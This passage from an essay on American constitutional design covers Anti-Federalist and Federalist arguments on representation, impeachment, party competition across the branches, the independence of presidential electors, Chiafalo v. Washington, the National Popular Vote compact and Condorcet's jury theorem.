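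Smith gave the fullest version of this argument on June 21, 1788, in a speech that appears in Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates*. He said that representatives should resemble the people they represent, know their wants and share their distresses. Educated men with leisure might understand commerce and finance, he said, but people of the "middling class" knew more about ordinary work and how a tax would fall on different households. He did not want to exclude the upper class, because exclusion would make it factious and discontented, but he wanted enough middling farmers in the House to control it.

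Smith thought the Constitution would keep those farmers out of the House without any rule against them. With so few seats, the office would be grand and its holders would live expensively, so sensible men of modest habits would not want it. In a district of thirty or forty thousand people, only someone conspicuous could unite enough voters. Ordinary people would divide their votes, encouraged by the great, who "easily form associations." Smith called the likely winners a "natural aristocracy," raised above others by birth, education, talent and wealth. The Federal Farmer estimated that this class had four or five thousand men, including governors, judges, senior officers, eminent lawyers and men of large property.

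Smith added that the common people would hardly ever unite behind anyone except a great man or "some popular demagogue, who will probably be destitute of principle." Madison had told the Philadelphia convention the opposite, that large districts removed the danger of demagogues. Neither man offered evidence, but Smith explained better why district size should matter. Voters who are too scattered to meet can combine only behind a name they have all heard, and a man may become widely known by stirring up anger as well as through good service.

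Smith also feared corruption in a small Congress. The two houses would have 91 members, of whom 46 would make a quorum, and he calculated that anyone who secured 24 of those could carry any measure. He treated the houses as one body, but counting them separately gives nearly the same total, 25, because a majority of a quorum is 17 members in the House and 8 in the Senate.

The critics thought indirect election made the problem worse. The essayist "Cato," also writing in New York, complained that the president would reach his office at "the fourth or fifth hand." Even James Wilson, who signed the Constitution, had supported popular election of the president during the Philadelphia convention.

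The Anti-Federalists proposed several remedies. Smith moved to double the initial number of representatives from 65 to 130. Brutus thought six years too long a term for senators, much as Aristotle had preferred short terms for magistrates. He also wanted to make senators step down after a time, called rotation, and to let state legislatures recall them before their terms ended. He reasoned that people who authorize someone to act for them should keep the power to replace him. These rules were familiar from the Articles of Confederation, under which the states appointed their members of Congress every year, could recall them at any time, and could not let them serve more than three years in six.

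When Smith's allies proposed rotation and recall for senators at the New York convention, Robert R. Livingston called rotation "an absurd species of ostracism." He argued that the people were the best judges of who should represent them, and that forbidding them to re-elect a good man abridged their rights. This objection is fairly strong, and it rests on democratic grounds, as the reform did. Recall has a different weakness, since a legislature that can dismiss a corrupt senator can also dismiss an honest one who has resisted a popular leader.

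Smith's remedy was probably too small for the problem he described. At his figure of three million people, 65 seats meant about 46,000 people for each representative, and 130 seats would still have meant about 23,000. Hume's parishes had roughly a thousand. A farmer who could not make himself known to 46,000 people would have had little more success with 23,000. Districts the size of Hume's parishes would have required a House of 3,000 members, and Smith himself said that a thousand were too many to deliberate.

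Smith eventually supported ratification. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Melancton Smith Speech 23 July 1788* (2025) explains that news of Virginia's ratification had divided the opponents, and that a few of their leaders, probably including Smith, decided that disunion was too dangerous. That decision did not depend on whether he had been right about large districts.

### Hamilton's and Madison's replies

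Hamilton had already answered the demand that representatives resemble their voters in *The Federalist 35*, an essay on taxation from January 1788. He calls the idea of representing every class by its own members "altogether visionary." He argues that it would never happen unless the Constitution reserved seats for each occupation, because people do not always want to vote for someone like themselves. Artisans, he says, know that merchants are their natural patrons, have more influence, and will defend the trade on which both depend. Landowners, large and small, share an interest in keeping land taxes low. Lawyers and other professional men, in his view, have no trade to protect, so they can judge between the rest. Hamilton expects a House made up mostly of merchants, landowners, and professional men, and thinks its members will inform themselves about everyone else because they need everyone's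 votes.

Hamilton is right that free elections do not produce legislators who resemble the voters, and that people can reasonably choose an agent who differs from them. His claim about shared interests is weaker. A merchant and an artisan may both want a tariff and still disagree about wages or debts. A great landowner and a small farmer may both want low taxes, but a tax that makes the landowner give up a luxury may force the farmer off his farm. This is why Smith thought representatives should know how a burden falls. Their need for votes answers his objection only if poor farmers can tell which candidate understands them.

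*The Federalist 57*, which scholars usually attribute to Madison, answers the charge that the House will come from the class with the least sympathy for the people, arguing that both rich and poor will vote and that the Constitution sets no test of wealth, birth, religion or profession for members. It then gives reasons to expect representatives to be loyal. Voters will have chosen them for qualities that promise good faith, and they will feel some gratitude for the honor. Their pride will attach them to a system that favors them. They must face the voters again after two years, and any law they make will also bind them and their friends.

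The essay also appeals to experience. The governors of New York and Massachusetts were elected statewide, and large districts already chose some state legislators, yet these elections had not produced traitors to liberty. This is a good answer to anyone who predicted that larger districts would immediately bring oppression. But the example of New York's governor, George Clinton, who presided over the ratifying convention as a leader of the Constitution's opponents, supports both sides. A large electorate had chosen him even though many of the old landed families disliked him. He was also a general and a long-serving governor, which fits Smith's prediction that only conspicuous men would win.

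Hamilton replied to Smith's speech in person the same day. In *Alexander Hamilton Speech*, he said that he hardly knew what his opponents meant by "aristocracy." He asked where in America they could find men with a permanent rank above their fellow citizens, and complained that Smith's definition made every distinguished man an aristocrat. These objections challenge Smith's use of the word but don't refute his prediction, because Smith had already granted that America had no hereditary ranks and had said that wealth and education would have much the same effect.

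The replies are strongest on accountability, because two-year terms and a broad electorate gave the people a real means of removing a House that oppressed them. The replies do not show that the House would include many ordinary people, and Hamilton did not expect it to.

### Election and distinction

The French political theorist Bernard Manin generalized the Anti-Federalists' suspicion in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). Greek writers commonly considered selection by lot democratic and election aristocratic or oligarchic. Manin argues that they were right about election, even where everyone can vote and anyone can stand. Voters may prefer a candidate for any reason, so candidates do not start equal. To choose among them, voters need a quality that sets one apart, and they will favor a quality they value and think uncommon. People who stand out also attract more attention,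 and becoming known costs money.

Manin thinks that elections have an aristocratic effect but also give voters democratic power. Every voter has an equal say in which qualities count as superior, and voters can dismiss the people they have chosen. He therefore does not conclude that elections are undemocratic, and he thinks this combination helps explain why they have satisfied people of very different views.

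If Manin is right, smaller districts would not have given Smith the legislature he wanted, one that resembled the people. They would have elected the most distinguished men of smaller places, and only selection by lot would reliably have produced that resemblance. Manin's argument also weakens the usual case for filters, because direct elections already favor people who seem exceptional. But wealth, eloquence and a talent for denouncing enemies can all make a candidate stand out without making him govern well, so an election can favor a demagogue for the same reason it favors a natural aristocrat.

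### Limits that do not depend on good rulers

Madison warns in *Federalist 10* that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm" while discussing conflicts of interest. He argues that nobody should judge his own case, yet legislators constantly do. When they pass a law about debts, the creditors and debtors among them are deciding their own dispute. Enlightened statesmen might settle such disputes fairly, but a constitution cannot count on having them, and even they would struggle to weigh distant effects properly against an immediate interest. A better filter would therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

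*The Federalist 51*, which scholars usually attribute to Madison, assumes that people in every branch of government will want power, and uses that desire to protect the constitution. Each branch should be independent, so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on the other branches for their pay. Each also needs the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," the essay explains, and a man's interest must be tied to the rights of his office. Even a senator who cared nothing for liberty would then defend the Senate's powers against a popular president, because those powers are his own.

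Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, Federalist No. 51 recommends dividing it into two houses chosen in different ways. The executive is weaker and needs extra protection. The states and the national government can also resist each other. The essay still calls dependence on the people the "primary" control on government. The other safeguards are "auxiliary precautions" for cases in which the people choose badly or their representatives betray them.

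The president's main check on Congress in this plan is the veto. Congress can override it only with two-thirds of each house, so in the first full Senate, with 26 members, the president and nine senators could have stopped any bill. Hamilton gives two reasons for this power in *The Federalist 73*. It lets the president defend the office against Congress, and it gives the country another chance to stop a bad law that Congress passed through haste, carelessness or design. He admits the veto will sometimes stop good laws too, but thinks a country with too many unstable laws should accept that loss.

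*The Federalist 71* explains why the president should also be able to resist the people for a time. Hamilton says the people usually intend the public good but do not always reason correctly about how to achieve it. Flatterers, the ambitious and the desperate surround them and win trust they do not deserve. When the people's wishes conflict with their interests, officials should hold out until the people have had time to reflect more calmly. He says people have sometimes built monuments to men who had the courage to displease them. A four-year term should give the president that courage, because the next election will seem far enough away.

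Hamilton's argument depends on selecting a good president. A four-year term and a veto help a firm president protect the people from a demagogue in Congress, but they also protect a president who is himself a demagogue. The veto stops only legislation, so limits on how a president uses the powers the office already has must come from Congress, the courts or the voters.

### The impeachment debate of July 20

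The delegates at Philadelphia considered this problem on July 20, 1787, the day after they first voted to use electors. Teaching American History's *CC Day 47* reprints Madison's notes of the debate. The draft allowed the executive to be removed on impeachment and conviction for "malpractice or neglect of duty." Charles Pinckney and Gouverneur Morris moved to strike this clause. Morris argued that re-election would be enough proof of a president's innocence, and that the power to impeach would make the president dependent on whoever held it.

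George Mason replied that candidates might corrupt the electors meant to screen them. He called this one objection to using electors and a special reason to allow impeachment. Without impeachment, a man who had bribed his way into office could escape punishment by bribing his way in again. William Davie of North Carolina added that a president who could not be impeached would use any means to get re-elected.

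Benjamin Franklin thought impeachment would benefit the president too. He observed that without it, people had assassinated hated rulers, who lost both their lives and the chance to clear their names. He later gave the example of the Dutch stadtholder, the Prince of Orange, whom many suspected of keeping his fleet from a planned meeting with the French. Because nobody could impeach him, there was no regular inquiry, and the suspicion grew into a violent conflict between his party and its opponents.

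Madison argued that a fixed term was not enough, because a president might become incapable, use the office for plunder or oppression, or betray the country to a foreign power, and he had no colleagues to restrain him. Madison thought an assembly was safer, because most of its members were unlikely to become incapable or corrupt at the same time, and the honest ones could restrain the others.

Rufus King gave the best argument against making the president impeachable. Judges held office during good behavior, he said, so there had to be a way to try them for bad behavior, but a president's electors would judge him every few years. King thought impeachment by the legislature would destroy the president's independence. Pinckney said that Congress would hold it "as a rod" over him and make his veto worthless. Morris eventually conceded that foreign powers might bribe a president, though he still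 wanted a method that would not make the president depend on the legislature. The Convention voted eight states to two to keep impeachment.

On September 8, the delegates changed the grounds for impeachment to treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors. The Constitutionalist's *July 20* (2021) argues that they still wanted to allow impeachment for failing in the duties of the office, but in language that would restrict the legislature more. The evidence for the September discussion is poorer. Bunk warns against putting too much weight on Madison's account of it, whereas Madison's notes for July 20 read like his usual record.

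The Constitution lets a majority of the House impeach an official and requires two-thirds of the senators present to convict. At North Carolina's convention in 1788, according to the University of Chicago Press's *Impeachment Clauses*, Joseph Taylor objected that trial by senators gave no security, because senators might judge matters in which they were involved. James Iredell answered that impeachment was one of the greatest securities for good conduct in office. Neither man discussed what would happen if senators wanted to protect a fellow member of their party.

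### When parties cross the branches

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that organized parties had undone much of Madison's plan. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarizes their thesis: government is driven mainly by competition between parties, not between branches. Madison's plan in *Federalist 51* depends on tying a senator's ambition to the Senate's power. In practice, that ambition depends at least as much on the party's success, because the party's voters and donors decide whether the senator keeps the seat. A senator from the president's party therefore gains little by weakening the president. On this view, checks work when different parties control different branches and mostly fail when one party controls them all. Levinson and Pildes therefore suggest giving the minority party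 in Congress more power to investigate.

The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) defends the Madisonian view, arguing that members of Congress ought to protect the institution's powers whoever is president. It argues that the separation of powers has broken down when members do so only against the other party, but concedes that Madison's mechanism works less well in Congress than elsewhere. Levinson and Pildes could accept most of this, since they were describing how members behave, not how they should. The National Constitution Center also lists polarization between two entrenched parties among the forces that have weakened Madison's devices for cooling political passions.

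Presidential impeachments provide a rough test. The Senate has tried presidents four times and has never convicted one. The table lists the article that came closest to conviction in each trial.

| Trial | Votes to convict | Votes needed | From the president's own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson, 1868 | 35 | 36 | 0 |
| Bill Clinton, 1999 | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, 2020 | 48 | 67 | 1 |
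| Donald Trump, 2021 | 57 | 67 | 7 |

Across the four trials, senators from the president's party cast about 157 votes, only 8 of them for conviction. This fits Levinson and Pildes's argument but does not prove it, because some or all of the acquittals may have been correct. Seven Republicans also broke with most of their party by voting to acquit Johnson, and without them the Senate would have convicted him easily.

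Richard Nixon's fall is the best evidence for Madison's view. In July 1974, six of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted for the first article of impeachment. A recording then showed that Nixon had tried to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary. Republican leaders told him he had lost most of his support in Congress, and he resigned before the full House voted. Members of a president's party can turn against him, though in Nixon's case it took a recording that the Supreme Court had forced him to hand over.

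### Congress and the courts up to late 2026

Party interest can restrain both parties. On September 15, 2026, the House voted 232 to 147, with 47 members voting "present," to block Texas Democrat Al Green's attempt to impeach President Trump over killings by federal immigration officers. Solender (2026) reports in *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help* that this was the third such vote in two years and that it divided the Democrats. Some who sided with Green complained privately that he was distracting voters from the party's message before the midterm elections. An opposition party may therefore hold back when it expects an impeachment to fail or to lose it votes.

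On November 10, the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a committee, which effectively ended the attempt. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had proposed the articles, was the only Republican to vote against the move, according to *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort* (Santaliz, 2026). His eight articles included charges that Hegseth had waged war without congressional authorization. Hegseth said he stood behind every operation, and Vice President Vance called the idea that he had committed impeachable crimes absurd. If ambition worked as *Federalist 51* describes, members of both parties should have been eager to defend Congress's power to authorize war.

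House leaders had already avoided the question once. NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reports that Massie's first resolution expired because Speaker Mike Johnson called an early recess before the midterms. Popli (2026), in *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*, sees the later vote as a sign that Trump still has a hold on Republicans in Congress, even after their heavy election losses. Democrats had won both chambers and could try again in the new Congress.

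But party loyalty does not explain the whole result. St. George (2026) reports in *Why 11 Democrats missed key House vote on Hegseth impeachment effort* that eleven Democrats missed the vote because of traffic, timing and other circumstances. If all of them had voted with Massie, and nothing else had changed, the motion would have failed by 215 to 211. Its failure would only have allowed a vote on the articles themselves. Removing Hegseth would still have required two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party was close to controlling.

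Judges have checked presidents of their own side more often than senators have. Federal judges serve during good behavior, so they do not need a party's support to stay in office. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, and two of his own appointees joined the majority. In 1974 it voted 8–0 to order President Nixon to surrender his recordings, and three of those votes came from his own appointees.

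The Supreme Court's record under Trump is mixed. According to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (2026), three liberal and three conservative justices ruled in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose global tariffs without Congress. Six justices also rejected his order limiting birthright citizenship. But the Court struck down laws that stopped presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies without cause, though it protected the leaders of the Federal Reserve. In 2024, it also ruled for Trump in a case that helped him avoid prosecution.

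Harvard Law Today's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* (2026) describes a conservative Court that also checked the administration, while ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026) puts more weight on what the president gained. Both descriptions fit the rulings. The tariff case also shows how narrow a judicial check can be, because a court can reject one claim to power but the official stays in office and can make another. Trump imposed new tariffs under other laws, and these remained in effect at the end of June while opponents challenged them.

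The second position therefore also has a selection problem. Constitutional limits work only when legislators and judges choose to enforce them, and somebody has to choose those legislators and judges. Madison was right that a constitution should not depend on always having enlightened statesmen, but his system still needs enough independent legislators and judges. In 406 BCE, Athens had a clear law against unlawful proposals, but it failed because the men who invoked it gave way to the crowd.

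### Three questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. A democrat may want farmers in the legislature for fairness' sake, even if lawyers would govern slightly better. But defenders of filters also made predictions, which their critics disputed on three points.

The disagreement is over whether intermediaries use their own judgment once voters or a party have chosen them. Hamilton expected electors to evaluate the candidates for themselves. Levinson and Pildes give a reason to doubt this, because an elector who owes the position to a party has much the same motive to follow it as a senator who does. The most informative cases are those in which an intermediary's supporters wanted one candidate and the intermediary had good reason to prefer another.

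Madison and Smith also disagreed about whether filters keep dangerous candidates out, and how many harmless ones they exclude as well. Madison thought that large districts would stop demagogues, while Smith thought that they would stop almost everyone except demagogues and the rich. Counting only the tyrants a filter blocked would not settle this, because a body that rejected every champion of the poor would block some future tyrants while also excluding harmless candidates, as Smith predicted.

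The remaining dispute is about **ability**, specifically whether intermediaries choose people who govern better than those the voters would have chosen. Jay was confident that they would, while Aristotle thought that the people might collectively judge as well as experts. This is the hardest of the three disputes to test, because nobody sees how the rejected candidate would have governed. The fairest comparison is between officials who did the same kind of job but were chosen in different ways.

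## Did the electors keep their independence?

Hamilton expected presidential electors to weigh the candidates for themselves, and he argued in *Federalist 68* that they would be hard to organize because they would meet separately on the same day. At the first election, in 1789, all 69 electors who voted gave one of their two votes to George Washington, so choosing the president took no judgment. Hamilton feared that John Adams, the favorite for vice president, might tie with Washington or even pass him, so ten months after *Federalist 68* he asked allies in several states to have some electors give their second votes to other men. Although the electors met separately, a few letters from Hamilton seem to have changed several votes, and Adams received only 34.

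### Pledges and party tickets

Washington retired in 1796, and two parties competed for the presidency. The Federalists backed Adams, and the Republicans (not the modern party) backed Thomas Jefferson. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), Justice Elena Kagan describes how would-be electors declared beforehand which candidate they would support. Legislatures chose the electors in some states and voters did in others, but both knew whom the electors planned to support. All but one elector voted for the expected presidential candidate.

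The exception was Samuel Miles of Pennsylvania. Jefferson's slate had narrowly won the statewide vote, but Federalist maneuvering put two Federalists, including Miles, into the state's delegation. Miles voted for Jefferson anyway. A Federalist complained in a newspaper that he had not chosen Miles to decide which man was fitter to be president: "I chuse him to act, not to think." Kagan takes the complaint as proof that people already expected electors to obey, though the near-unanimity of the other electors is better evidence than one partisan's letter. Miles is also a poor example of an independent elector, since on Kagan's account he was following the state's voters instead of his party.

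Electors lost their independence quickly because voters cared about who would become president, and an elector, who served for one day, had no record to run on. A would-be elector who promised to use his own judgment might not vote for Adams, so Adams's supporters had reason to prefer one who promised to do so. Parties could therefore eliminate independent electors without any law, by nominating reliable ones.

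Electors still used some discretion with their second votes. In 1796 some New England Federalists left Thomas Pinckney, their party's candidate for vice president, off their ballots because they feared he would overtake Adams. Adams won with 71 votes, and Pinckney's 59 let Jefferson take second place with 68, so the president and vice president led opposing parties.

In 1800 every elector who voted for Jefferson also voted for his running mate, Aaron Burr, and the two tied at 73. The Federalists had avoided a tie between their own candidates by having one Rhode Island elector give his second vote to John Jay. The Republican tie sent the election to the House, where many Federalists preferred Burr, and Jefferson won on the 36th ballot. Hamilton loathed Jefferson but lobbied for him because he thought Burr more dangerous.

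The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, had electors vote separately for president and vice president. It also reduced the House's choice from five candidates to three. Kagan writes that separate ballots "made party-line voting safe." Because each elector now named only one person for president, the change also ended the advantage that the original system gave, at least on paper, to a man whom most electors found acceptable but few liked best.

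### Winner-take-all and Madison's letter of 1823

The states also changed how they chose electors. In 1796 Virginia and North Carolina elected them by district, and one elector from each state voted for Adams. If those two votes had gone to Jefferson, he would have won the presidency by 70 to 69. Virginia switched to a statewide vote before the 1800 election, and all 21 of its electors voted for Jefferson.

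The dominant party in any state had the same reason to switch, because dividing the state's electors while other states voted as blocs helped the other side. By 1836 every state except South Carolina, where the legislature still chose the electors, gave all of them to the statewide winner. Today only Maine and Nebraska divide theirs by district. The change removed what was left of the local knowledge that Hume had valued. Voters who might have known their own district's elector now voted for a statewide list of party names. By the early twentieth century, many ballots did not list the electors at all.

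Madison disliked the result, and in August 1823 he answered George Hay, a Virginia lawyer who had sent him an essay on reforming the system. Madison recalled that the framers mostly had district elections in mind, and that states had abandoned them to counter other states that voted as a bloc. He wanted to restore districts. As Ballot Access News' *James Madison, in 1823, Wanted to Change Electoral College System* explains, he also proposed that each elector name a first and a second choice for president. If neither set of votes produced a majority, the whole Congress would decide, with one vote per member.

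That last change would have greatly reduced the small states' influence. When the House chose a president, Delaware's vote counted as much as New York's. In a joint ballot of both houses, Delaware would have had 3 votes and New York 36. Madison thought a bargain was possible. Freedom Formula's *A Page from Our Book* quotes a letter to Jefferson in which he predicted that the smaller states would approve of one reform and the larger states of the other. Presumably he meant that small states would welcome districts, which would break up the large states' blocs.

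Madison no longer expected much independent judgment from electors. He told Hay that they were generally the "mere mouths" of their constituents, though voters might sometimes let them decide for themselves. He also thought an elector could be useful by switching to his constituents' second choice once their first had no hope of winning. This is a much smaller role than the "successive filtrations" he had recommended in 1787.

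Madison would have let Congress choose only between the top two candidates, though he wrote that the third-place candidate might beat either of them in a straight contest and so be "the real preference of the Voters." In a body of 100, for example, 40 members might like A best, 35 B and 25 C, with C the second choice of everyone who prefers A or B. C would come third, yet would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. Madison still leaned toward two candidates because three parties without a majority might keep Congress from deciding promptly.

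Foley argues in *The Real Preference of Voters* that this passage shows a thorough understanding of Condorcet, who had made such one-on-one comparisons the test of a fair election. Madison received Condorcet's main work on the subject in 1788, but as a gift to pass on to Virginia's governor. He had it for about nine days, and the scholars Iain McLean and Arnold Urken doubt that he could have absorbed it in that time. Foley is right that Madison understood the main idea by 1823, but it is less clear that he got it from Condorcet, whom the letter does not name. Madison had spent decades in legislatures, where he could have learned it by watching compromise candidates lose in this way.

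He remained suspicious of winners who lacked a majority. In a letter to Henry Lee, reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Amendment XII*, he wrote that the more candidates there are, the less reliably a plurality shows what the majority wants. Congress adopted none of his reforms. In February 1825 the House, voting by state, elected John Quincy Adams although Andrew Jackson had won more electoral votes.

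### Broken pledges and the attempt of 2016

By 2020, electors had cast about 180 "faithless" votes, for president or vice president, out of more than 23,000. More than a third date from 1872, when the Democratic nominee, Horace Greeley, died just after Election Day and his electors had to find someone else. The rest make up about half of one percent of all the votes electors have cast. No faithless vote has changed who became president or vice president.

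Kagan adds that votes by electors who broke with their party never came close to changing an election's outcome, which is slightly too strong. In 1836 the 23 electors from Virginia refused to support Richard Mentor Johnson, their party's candidate for vice president, who had lived openly with an enslaved woman as his wife. Johnson fell one vote short of a majority, so the Senate had to elect him. The electors were protesting his private life, though, and hardly making the careful comparison of merit that Hamilton had described.

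The small number of broken pledges does not prove that electors never had good reason to break them. Parties choose electors for loyalty, so a delegation might vote for a terrible nominee as readily as for a good one. The 2016 election is more informative, because some electors openly tried to block a candidate they considered unfit.

Donald Trump won states with 306 electoral votes, and Hillary Clinton won states with 232. A few Democratic electors hoped to persuade at least 37 Republican electors to abandon Trump, which would have left him without a majority and sent the election to the House. To encourage them, three electors in Washington State, Peter Chiafalo, Levi Guerra and Esther John, broke their pledges to Clinton and voted for Colin Powell, a Republican and former secretary of state. Only two Republican electors abandoned Trump, while five Democratic electors defected from Clinton,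 so the final count was 304 to 227.

Supporters of the attempt relied on *Federalist 68*, arguing that if the electors were there to stop an unqualified candidate, this was the time to do it. Some added that Clinton had won nearly three million more votes than Trump, so a revolt would not defy the country's voters. These arguments do not fit together well, since the first would have electors think for themselves and the second would have them follow the national popular vote instead of their state's. Only the first could support voting for Powell, who had not run.

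Foley calls Trump a demagogue, a description that Trump's supporters reject. Yoo (2019), who wants to keep the Electoral College, concedes in *A Defense of the Electoral College in the Age of Trump* that it failed to filter out "a candidate such as Trump" but says that Trump won fairly under its modern rules.

The attempt also had practical problems. Millions of people had voted on the understanding that the electors would keep their pledges, and could not hold a faithless elector to account afterward. Electors in 2016 probably knew little more about the candidates than ordinary newspaper readers did, whereas the framers had hoped that electors would be better informed than voters. The House would probably have defeated the plan anyway, because Republicans controlled 32 of the 50 state delegations and Trump would have been one of the three candidates they had to choose from.

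Hamilton had also counted on nobody knowing in advance which electors to corrupt, but their names were public for weeks. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, note that electors faced organized pressure campaigns and death threats, and that two resigned rather than vote. Independence would have taken considerable courage, and the people who selected these electors had not looked for it.

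### *Chiafalo v. Washington*

Washington State fined Chiafalo, Guerra and John $1,000 each. The three argued that the Constitution let electors vote as they pleased, and lost in the state courts. A federal appeals court then reached the opposite conclusion about Colorado, which had removed an elector for breaking his pledge. The Supreme Court took up the question, and at the hearings several justices worried that free electors could disenfranchise voters and cause chaos in a close election. On July 6, 2020, the Court ruled that a state may punish an elector who breaks a pledge. All nine justices agreed on the result. The Court also upheld Colorado's law that day, SCOTUSblog reports.

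The Court had already held, in *Ray v. Blair* (1952), that a state could let a party require its electors to take a pledge. *Chiafalo* concerned whether a state could enforce one. The Constitution lets each state appoint electors as its legislature directs, and Kagan, writing for eight justices, reasoned that the power to appoint includes the power to set conditions, such as keeping a pledge. She found nothing else in the text that gives electors a right to vote as they choose. The electors argued that the words "elector," "vote" and "ballot" imply a free choice. Kagan answered that a man who always votes as his wife or his union tells him to is still voting.

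Kagan's best evidence is the oath Maryland required of the electors who chose its senate. They had to swear to pick the men they believed best qualified "in their judgment and conscience." The framers knew about Maryland's system but did not copy the oath. Kagan concedes that Hamilton and Jay expected electors to use discretion, but argues that the Constitution does not require it.

The rest of the opinion relies on practice since 1796, and this argument is somewhat weaker. Electors could have had a right to disobey even if they usually obeyed, and Congress had counted the faithless votes. Kagan replies that only one of those votes had ever been challenged, and that the state concerned had no law against faithless voting. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but not with her reading of the text. He thought the clause on appointing electors imposed a duty on the states rather than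 granting them a power, and that they could bind electors because the Constitution does not forbid it.

The decision allows states to bind electors but does not require it. At the time, 32 states and the District of Columbia had pledge laws, but only 15 states backed them with a penalty, usually removal of the elector. The Court also left open what should happen if a candidate dies before the electors vote, as Greeley did. Some states release their electors in that case, which is probably the most useful discretion electors have left. No elector broke a pledge in 2020 or 2024.

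### The popular vote compact

Abolishing the electors would take a constitutional amendment. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would keep them, but each member state would appoint the electors of the candidate with the most votes nationwide, even if another candidate won that state. The compact takes effect only when its members have at least 270 electoral votes, a majority. According to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, they must have that many on July 20 of an election year for the compact to govern that election.

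Virginia joined the compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*), bringing it to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes. Kaback (2026), in *Is this the end of the Electoral College?*, gives the same total on December 4. In the November elections, Democrats won full control of five more states, Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61 electoral votes according to National Popular Vote (2026), the group campaigning for the compact. Greene (2026), in *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here’s How*, points out that the party must still decide whether to use that power.

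To reach 270 electoral votes, the compact needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan, and only one of Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada can stay out. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) that if Pennsylvania and Wisconsin joined, two of the other three states would be enough, but Arizona and Nevada have only 17 votes together, which would leave the compact at 268. Pennsylvania's governor favors a national popular vote, Wisconsin's wants to discuss the compact with legislators, and Arizona's declined to take a position. A Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed the compact in 2019, saying that it would weaken small states.

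Opponents of the compact are likely to sue, partly because the Constitution forbids agreements between states without the consent of Congress. Wegman (2026), in *The Supreme Court Tees Up Electoral College Reform*, argues that more than a century of nearly unanimous rulings has laid the legal groundwork for the compact. *Chiafalo* could help either side. It reads the states' power to appoint electors broadly, which supports the compact, but it also describes a tradition of electors voting for the candidate their own state's voters chose, which the compact would end. Olson (2026), in *The “Compact” To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*, raises the more practical problem that a state's leaders might refuse to carry out the agreement after seeing the results.

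Yoo opposes direct election because he thinks voting by state breaks up rash popular movements and makes the country less likely to elect a demagogue. His argument, like much of Hamilton's, depends on geography rather than the electors' judgment. The record so far gives it little support. In 2016 the state-by-state system elected Trump, whom Yoo says it should have filtered out, even though he lost the national popular vote. In 2024 Trump won both, so the choice of system made no difference.

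Foley would address the danger by changing how people vote. He bases his proposal on Madison's remark to Hay and calls for elections with three finalists. A candidate whom most voters prefer to each of the others could win even without a major party's nomination. Voters would then do some of the work that the framers had assigned to electors.

### The Senate before 1913

State legislators, who elected senators until 1913, were better placed than presidential electors to stay independent, because they held real offices and had reputations of their own. But voters and parties learned to bind them to candidates too. In June 1858 the Republicans of Illinois named Abraham Lincoln as their "first and only choice" for the Senate, and he debated the sitting Democrat, Stephen Douglas, seven times across the state. Neither man's name was on the ballot. People voted for state legislators, knowing which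 candidate each would support. Republicans won more votes statewide, but the districts favored the Democrats, as did the seats not up for election that year. The legislature elected Douglas by 54 votes to 46.

The contest between Lincoln and Douglas shows how indirect election could fail in two ways at once. Nearly all the legislators had committed themselves beforehand, so they did not compare the candidates on their merits, and their votes did not faithfully reproduce the popular vote either. A voter who liked Lincoln but preferred the local Democrat on schools or roads also had to give up one preference for the other.

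Where legislators kept some freedom, the results were often bad. Between 1891 and 1905, legislatures in twenty states deadlocked 45 times over Senate seats. Delaware had no senators from 1901 to 1903. Hamilton had warned that standing bodies could be "tampered with" beforehand, and some legislatures were. William Clark, a copper magnate, resigned his seat in 1900 after a Senate committee found that his supporters had bribed Montana legislators. In 1912 the Senate voted to unseat William Lorimer of Illinois for similar reasons. These scandals gave reformers vivid examples, though they do not show how common bribery was.

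Oregon gave voters a say in choosing senators without amending the Constitution. Candidates for the legislature could sign a pledge to elect whichever Senate candidate won a popular vote. In 1909 this led a mostly Republican legislature to elect George Chamberlain, a Democrat. Because the pledge required Republicans to vote against their own party, it tested their obedience more than most presidential elections have tested that of electors. By 1912 more than half the states gave voters some direct part in choosing senators. The Seventeenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, required popular election in every state.

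### Why independence matters

Condorcet's jury theorem shows what a body of electors loses when its members stop judging for themselves. Under the theorem, the majority in a large group is more likely to be right than the majority in a small one, if members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Suppose an odd number *n* of electors choose between two candidates, one of whom is better, and each elector independently picks the better one with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* electors are right.

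| How 101 electors decide | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| Half the time independently, half the time all copying one source that is right 60% of the time | 79% |
| Always copying that source | 60% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

The second figure is the average of 98% and 60%. Adding electors barely helps in that case, because even an infinite number would be right only 80% of the time. Copying a more accurate source would help, but a newspaper or party leader would have to be right more than 98% of the time to improve on 101 independent electors.

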